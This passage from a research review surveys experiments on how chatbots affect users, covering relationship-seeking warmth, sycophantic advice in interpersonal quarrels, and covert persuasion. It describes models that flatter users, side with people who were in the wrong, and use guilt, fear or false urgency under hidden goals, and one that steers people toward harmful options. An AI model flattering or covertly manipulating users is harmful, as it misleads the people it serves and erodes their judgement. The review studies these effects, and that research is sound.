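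The experiment also showed that simulated users are an imperfect substitute for people. Kirk and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as people did, but they placed less value on relationship-seeking. They were also far more sycophantic, averaging 3.4 out of 10 compared with 1.2 for people. In the human conversations, a more sycophantic message from either side predicted a more sycophantic one from the other. With simulated users, the model became slightly less sycophantic after the user flattered it. A chatbot trained on simulated conversations could therefore learn different habits from one trained on real ones, and might end up either more or less sycophantic.

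### Four weeks with a companionable chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what a warmer chatbot does to people over time, which PRISM-X can't show. They set the warmth themselves by applying activation steering to Llama 3.1 70B at one of five strengths from −1 to +1. At positive strengths the chatbot joked, expressed feelings and claimed experiences of its own, while at negative strengths it was cold and formal.

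The study had 3,534 participants, all in the UK, and 2,028 signed up for repeated conversations. They talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier sessions. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

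The table shows how the relationship-seeking versions compared with the relationship-avoiding ones over the four weeks.

| What participants reported (0–100 scales) | Difference |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot was likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| They felt connected and understood | +10.3 |
| They were sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
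| They relied on it or wanted to discuss problems with it | +2.7 |
| They saw it as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| They expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The researchers assigned the versions at random, so these differences are good evidence that warmth affects people. The effects were largest at moderate warmth, and the warmest version put some people off.

Kirk and colleagues argue that people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The evidence that they liked it less is fairly clear. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. About half of that change came from rising ratings for the other versions. The evidence that people grew more attached is weaker. Sadness at the end of the week rose in every group, by about 2 points a week, and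 only slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. Participants also felt less understood by the chatbot each week.

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting from it rose or fell. About 23% became sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. But if each trend rose or fell at random, independently of the other, about a quarter of people would fall into this group anyway. Comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. It implies that one extra person fell into the group for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. For people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot and discussed emotional topics, the figure was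 one extra person in every 11, compared with people who used a colder chatbot and discussed political topics.

Calling this addiction would overstate the evidence. Addicted people continue despite harm, and the trial found no average harm from relationship-seeking. Emotional health was the same on average with both kinds of chatbot, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a difference larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. People also commonly feel sad when a pleasant daily routine ends. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but the relationship-seeking versions didn't receive significantly more goodbyes on average than the colder ones.

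The null result for emotional health doesn't rule out harm to a small share of users. If the warmer chatbot had worsened emotional health by half a standard deviation in 2% of users, the average would have moved by only 0.01 standard deviations, well within the margin of error. Both groups used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't compare using one with using none. It also couldn't test whether warmth makes people return of their own accord, because the researchers paid them to come back.

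Giving the chatbot memory had surprisingly little effect. Participants easily noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, and those whose chatbot did saw it as slightly more of a friend, but memory made no difference to how much they liked it or to their health. This is weak evidence against the idea that memory makes slow influence much stronger, at least over a month.

### Why the steering trial leaves the cause open

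The trial shows what relationship-seeking does to people, but not where it comes from in commercial chatbots, because the researchers produced it deliberately rather than as a by-product of training. They built the steering pattern from nearly 16,000 pairs of replies written by language models. Each pair had a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one, and the researchers marked the relationship-seeking one as preferred. The method resembles DPO, but it didn't use users' approval.

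Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same 100 prompts and found that relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was about as warm as their chatbot when set to a strength of 0.28, not far below the strength that had the largest effects. Training on approval could explain the trend, but companies may also have made their chatbots friendlier on purpose, and newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

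In PRISM-X, preference training raised relationship-seeking by 0.63 points. In the steering study, one unit of strength raised a similar score by 2.39 points, so the training effect in PRISM-X would correspond to about a quarter of a unit. The warm and cold groups in the trial differed by 1.5 units on average, about six times as much. If effects grew in proportion, an extra round of preference training would add about 1 point to people's sadness at parting, instead of 6. This comparison is rough, since the two studies used different models and graders, and the effects of warmth did not grow in a straight line. It still suggests that the trial's headline differences are much larger than one would expect from a single round of training like the one in PRISM-X.

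Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial used a slightly narrower range of strengths, but participants with a warm chatbot probably still had a more sycophantic one, so flattery may account for some of the effects.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, more directly studied flattery of people describing a quarrel. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They had to choose between two verdicts, so choosing at random would have produced about the same result. The figure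 alone therefore can't distinguish sycophancy from poor judgement. But in another data set, where the models could answer freely, they endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest actions on which they took a clear position.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the forum quarrels and read a reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns talking with a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives.

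After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic version gave themselves a rating about one point higher, on a seven-point scale, for being in the right. They were half a point less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behaviour. In the imagined quarrels, the effect on willingness to repair the relationship was two to three times as large, and the effect on feeling in the right was 1.5 to 2 times as large. Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made a significant difference.

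The live experiment had no ordinary adviser, so its results don't show how sycophancy compares with ordinary advice, though they are often read that way. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed one version of the AI to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups could come from the support, the condemnation or both, and the experiment can't separate them. If a balanced adviser would have left people halfway between the two groups, sycophancy would have moved them by about half a point. The comparison is fairer in the imagined quarrels, where the critical reply at least matched what most readers of the forum thought.

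The experiments are more informative about why training might favour such replies. In the live study, participants rated the sycophantic version's replies 9% higher, trusted that version more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A developer who trained on ratings and return visits would therefore reward the version that made people less willing to apologize. However, the comparison was again with a chatbot that condemned participants, and one that criticized them tactfully might have earned better ratings.

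Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic version mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and said less about how that person might see things. Participants described both versions as objective about equally often, so many of them apparently did not notice that the sycophantic one was one-sided.

The researchers had instructed the live chatbot to be sycophantic, but it sided with users about as often as commercial models do without such an instruction. If this kind of sycophancy counts as manipulation, the study therefore supports the claims that ordinary models manipulate users unasked and that this changes what people say they intend to do. It doesn't show whether feedback training caused the sycophancy, or whether anyone later behaved differently towards the other person.

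### Ordinary use and planted opinions

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI report a four-week trial with 981 people that came closer to everyday use. They randomly varied whether people used ChatGPT by text or by one of two voices, and whether they talked about personal matters. People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier, depend on it more emotionally and spend less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. In a companion study of millions of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. Neither study compared versions of ChatGPT that differed in how they were trained on feedback.

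Political opinions provide a clearer example of influence without an instruction to persuade. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. Nobody had told the models to favour either side, but about a fifth of Donald Trump's supporters supported him less afterwards. The models may not account for all of this change, because the figure only compares support before and after the conversations, and firm supporters have more room to move down than up. The researchers also found that models leaned more towards Joe Biden after instruction tuning and later training than before it. This suggests that something in that training increased the lean, but it doesn't show that people's ratings of the models' answers were responsible.

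In other experiments, researchers deliberately built an opinion into the tool. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to suggest arguments for one side. People who used it were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way. This is good evidence that a slanted tool can shift its users' opinions even if they only asked for help with writing. The experiment doesn't show whether training on approval would produce a consistent slant. It might not, because raters may reward agreement with whoever is asking.

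### Models with a goal to pursue

Google DeepMind ran the largest experiments on manipulative tactics, with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants for their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Participants then either discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side. In one group, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a covert goal but told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

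An LLM judge checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one of these in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. These rates cover only public policy, because the researchers had not validated the judge on the other topics.

The second figure, 8.8%, shows how often Gemini used manipulative tactics when it had a side to argue for and a reason to hide it. No group in the study talked to a model without a persuasive goal, so the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant uses such tactics unasked.

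Using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make the model more influential. On public policy, both versions of the model changed views more than the cards did. The two versions did not differ significantly, although one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other. On investments, the model with instructions to manipulate was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but not at reversing views or getting people to stake money. On supplements, it reversed more views than the model with only a covert goal, which was worse than the cards at strengthening views.

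The researchers also found that people changed their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more in those where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. No tactic was significantly related to what people did. These correlations are hard to interpret, because a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence, and it suggests that most of the influence came from ordinary advocacy.

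Conversation itself may explain much of the advantage over the cards. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, and GPT-4.5 52% more.

A smaller experiment includes the group that DeepMind's lacks. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people rate four options, one good and three harmful, in imagined situations such as choosing a product or handling a quarrel. Participants then talked to a neutral assistant, one with a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, or one with both that incentive and a list of psychological tactics.

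In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral assistant and 42.3% with the assistant that had a hidden incentive. Adding the list of tactics made little difference (41.5%). The results for purchases were similar, at roughly 60% for both manipulative assistants, although the paper gives two different figures for the neutral one, 28.3% and 35.8%. The neutral assistant was meant to help people find the best option, so the gap reflects both the effect of harmful advice and the absence of helpful advice.

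Participants' ratings of the assistants matter more for feedback training. In the emotional situations, 86.4% of participants found the assistant with the hidden incentive helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral one. For purchases, the figures were 86.8% and 97.5%. Training on ratings like those from the emotional situations would barely penalize an assistant for steering people towards maladaptive ways of handling a quarrel. It wouldn't reward the steering either, unless something else, such as the warmer feeling that comes with agreement, raised the assistant's ratings.

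### How large slow influence might be

Most of these experiments measured people straight after one conversation, but the main worry about a chatbot in daily use is that small pushes add up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

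Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times as much, or 21 points on the same question. Some of that larger effect would probably fade, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would fall to between 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations, still about four times the covert effect.

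This is the best available evidence on the size of slow, hidden influence, and it is reassuring about politics. The effect was small even though the chatbot had a fixed target and eight weeks to work on it, and a chatbot trained on approval would have no particular policy to promote. Influence this small would also be hard to detect. By the formula in the previous section, a study would need about 13,600 people per group to find an effect of 0.034 reliably, before adjusting for their earlier answers.

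The result is less reassuring about personal advice. The covert chatbot could argue only when people raised the topic, and most people presumably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often, but someone unhappy at work may bring it up every evening. The covert chatbot also argued against what people already believed, whereas one that had learned to please its users would mostly encourage what they were already inclined to do. An employee who half wants to resign may need much less persuading than a voter with a settled view on economic policy.
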